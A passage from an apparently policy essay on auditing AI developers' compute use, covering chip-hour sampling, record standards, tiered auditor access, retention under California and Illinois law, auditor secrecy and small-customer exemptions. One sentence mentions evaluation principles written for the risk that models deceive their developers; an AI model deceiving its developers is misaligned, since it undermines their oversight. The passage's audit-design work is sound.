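| Larger developer, 28.8 million chip-hours | 10²³ FLOP | 0.1% | 3,105 |
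| Larger developer, 28.8 million chip-hours | 10²⁵ FLOP | 9.6% | 30 |

The inspections of chips that Shavit proposed follow the same pattern, with large runs needing few checks and small ones a great many.

Sampling by chip-hours can also protect privacy. About 42 of the 71 draws for the invented developer would land on the three jobs of the main run, so the auditor would open only about 30 job records. The auditor would not see most of the small experiments or who ran them.

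The operator should give the auditor a hash of the complete log before the auditor draws the sample. Otherwise the operator could alter a record after learning that the auditor had chosen it. A sample can't reveal a job that the operator left out of the log, but reconciling the log with the bill can, because the bill would still include the missing job's hours.

### Four options for a standard

The least intrusive standard would require only each customer's total chip-hours, by type of chip. Heim and Egan, and later Heim and colleagues, favored building oversight on such records, which providers already hold and customers can hardly falsify. The totals reveal little about a customer's work, and an auditor could use them to clear most customers at once, but only those who were never a concern. A frontier developer's total will be far above any threshold, and it would not show how the company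 divided those chip-hours.

A standard could instead require job records for everything that runs in a data center. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* comes close with its register of workloads. An auditor could use the records to reconcile the hours, draw samples and trace an incident. Schedulers already write most of these records, so the extra cost would be modest. But the auditor would receive a history of every project and employee, including those at companies that have never trained a large model. The auditor would also still have to check the labels. A thief who copied the records would learn the research plans of every customer in the building. In a bare-metal rental, the provider might not have the job records at all.

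The third possibility is a register of training runs and models. The developer would list each run above a minimum size with its FLOP, the method of estimating them, the weights it started from and any synthetic data it used. The EU's notifications are a brief version of such a register, and Shavit's training transcripts are a very detailed one. A register fits the law best, since the thresholds in the EU, California and Illinois all apply to models. It would also be short, because the minimum size would exclude nearly all of the small runs that fill logs like Moshi's. Runs that continue from the same weights would have to count as one, or a developer could build a large model in small steps. But a register contains only what the developer chooses to enter, and an auditor would have no reason to suspect an undeclared run from the entries alone.

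A tiered rule would give auditors coarse records first and finer ones only for a stated reason. Heim and colleagues proposed a similar rule for governments, with providers reporting a customer only on reasonable suspicion. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a related approach in which evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. Apollo wrote its principles for the risk that models might deceive their developers, but the approach could also apply to compute. In a compute audit, the claim might be that the company trained no undeclared model above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the auditor would ask only for records that bear on it.

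The tiers might look like this:

| Records the auditor sees | When |
|---|---|
| Chip-hours for each customer, a register of large runs, total tokens served | Every audit |
| A random sample of job records, with codes in place of names | Every audit |
| All job records and stored hardware readings for the hours in question | Too many unexplained hours, or a faulty job in the sample |
| Names of responsible staff, and agents' transcripts | An incident, or a discrepancy the developer cannot explain |

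With a limit of 27,800 unexplained hours, the invented developer's gap of 20,000 hours would not open the third tier. If the developer's chips had the faster 8-bit mode, the limit would fall to about 18,400 hours and the same gap would open that tier.

Tiers can fail because a developer that hides its work well may never give cause for a closer look. Sampling in every audit partly addresses this, because it requires no suspicion. Both sides also have to agree in advance on the numbers or events that count as triggers, or they would argue over each request about whether the auditor had sufficient cause. Tiers also protect privacy less than they first appear to, because the operator has to collect and keep the finer records for everyone in case a trigger occurs. They limit who reads those records but don't reduce what a thief or a curious employee of the operator could find.

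### Who keeps the records, and for how long

The simplest way to limit copies is to leave the records where they are. The provider would keep the bills, the developer would keep the job records and the register, and the auditor would read them on site. Illinois allows a developer to require review on its premises and to restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials, provided the auditor still gets access to everything necessary for the audit.

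California, by contrast, requires a registered auditor to keep any documentation needed to show the basis of its results for at least ten years. If a firm audited one developer for both states, the developer could forbid it to copy records that California expects it to keep. As a compromise, the auditor could take away the sampled jobs' codes, hashes and chip-hours, along with the result of each check. In a dispute, the developer would have to produce the original records, and the hashes would show whether it had changed them. It is unclear whether California would accept this as sufficient documentation.

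The Illinois act requires the developer to keep the audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years, but it sets no retention period for the compute records behind the report. Those records need different periods. Compute totals and links between models should be kept as long as the model is in use, because later training adds to its compute and another company may inherit its weights. Job records should be kept at least until the auditor has examined the year they cover. An auditor might not examine a job from January 2028 until early 2029, so 18 months would be a reasonable minimum. The detailed hardware readings can be deleted much sooner, perhaps after the 90 days suggested earlier, unless someone has disputed a result. Most of them would be gone before an annual audit, so the monitor would have to classify jobs as they ran, or the auditor would have to draw a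 sample every month or two.

### Auditor secrecy

An auditor that works for several developers would learn how much compute each one has and what share goes to training. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, describes measures that Anthropic and OpenAI discussed with embedded evaluators to address this kind of risk, including having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure would protect secrets well but could leave too few qualified people to do the audits.

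In early October, both companies also wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people familiar with the talks. Anthropic said this was not true of all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether the redactions were major.

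A compute audit should be easier to publish than a safety evaluation, because its main findings are short. An auditor could report that verified records accounted for all but a stated amount of compute, that this amount was below the limit, and that it found no faults in a sample of a given size. The report might not even need to give the unexplained amount if it stated the limit. METR did something similar for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), preparing a private report for each company, letting the companies approve which confidential information it could disclose, and then writing a public report.

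Readers also need to know what the auditor did not see. California requires an auditor's report to describe material gaps in evidence or access, and Illinois requires a description of the method and the kind of information reviewed. But California's report goes to the company under audit, which has no duty to publish it. In Illinois the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days, and the act entitles state officials only to the redacted copy. A developer could remove the compute figures as trade secrets, though it would have to describe and justify the redaction. A compute standard could forbid redacting the list of records the auditor saw.

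Secrecy is weaker in California in one respect, because the final text of AB 1405 dropped a clause that barred auditors from disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances. A developer would have to rely on its contract with the auditor, trade secret law, or professional rules if the auditor is an accountant. A standard for compute records should include its own duty of secrecy and extend it to information about the developer's customers and staff, who have no contract with the auditor.

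An auditor's independence also affects secrecy, because an auditor with other business in the industry has more uses for what it learns. Accenture runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators has opposed such ties in an open letter. Illinois forbids a financial interest between auditor and developer. California's test is broader and covers business relationships that could reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's judgement. Anthropic has proposed a system that would rate evaluators and assign them to developers, so that companies could not choose a lenient one.

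### Small customers

A data center's records cover many customers who could not have trained a large model. A chip with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second can do at most 3.2 × 10²² FLOP in a year. A customer would need about 317 such chips for the whole year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 210 if the chips had the faster 8-bit mode. A standard with that threshold could require only the billing total for customers with fewer than 210 chips. At a threshold of 10²³ FLOP, this exemption would be of almost no use, because four chips could pass the threshold in a year. A university department might then face the same demands for records as a much larger company.

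The provider could report the exempt customers as a single line giving their number and combined chip-hours. The data center's total would still add up, and the auditor would not learn who those customers were. The provider would first have to group accounts that share an ultimate owner, since a developer could otherwise rent 200 chips through each of 50 subsidiaries. This check uses ownership records, so nobody would have to look at what a small customer ran.
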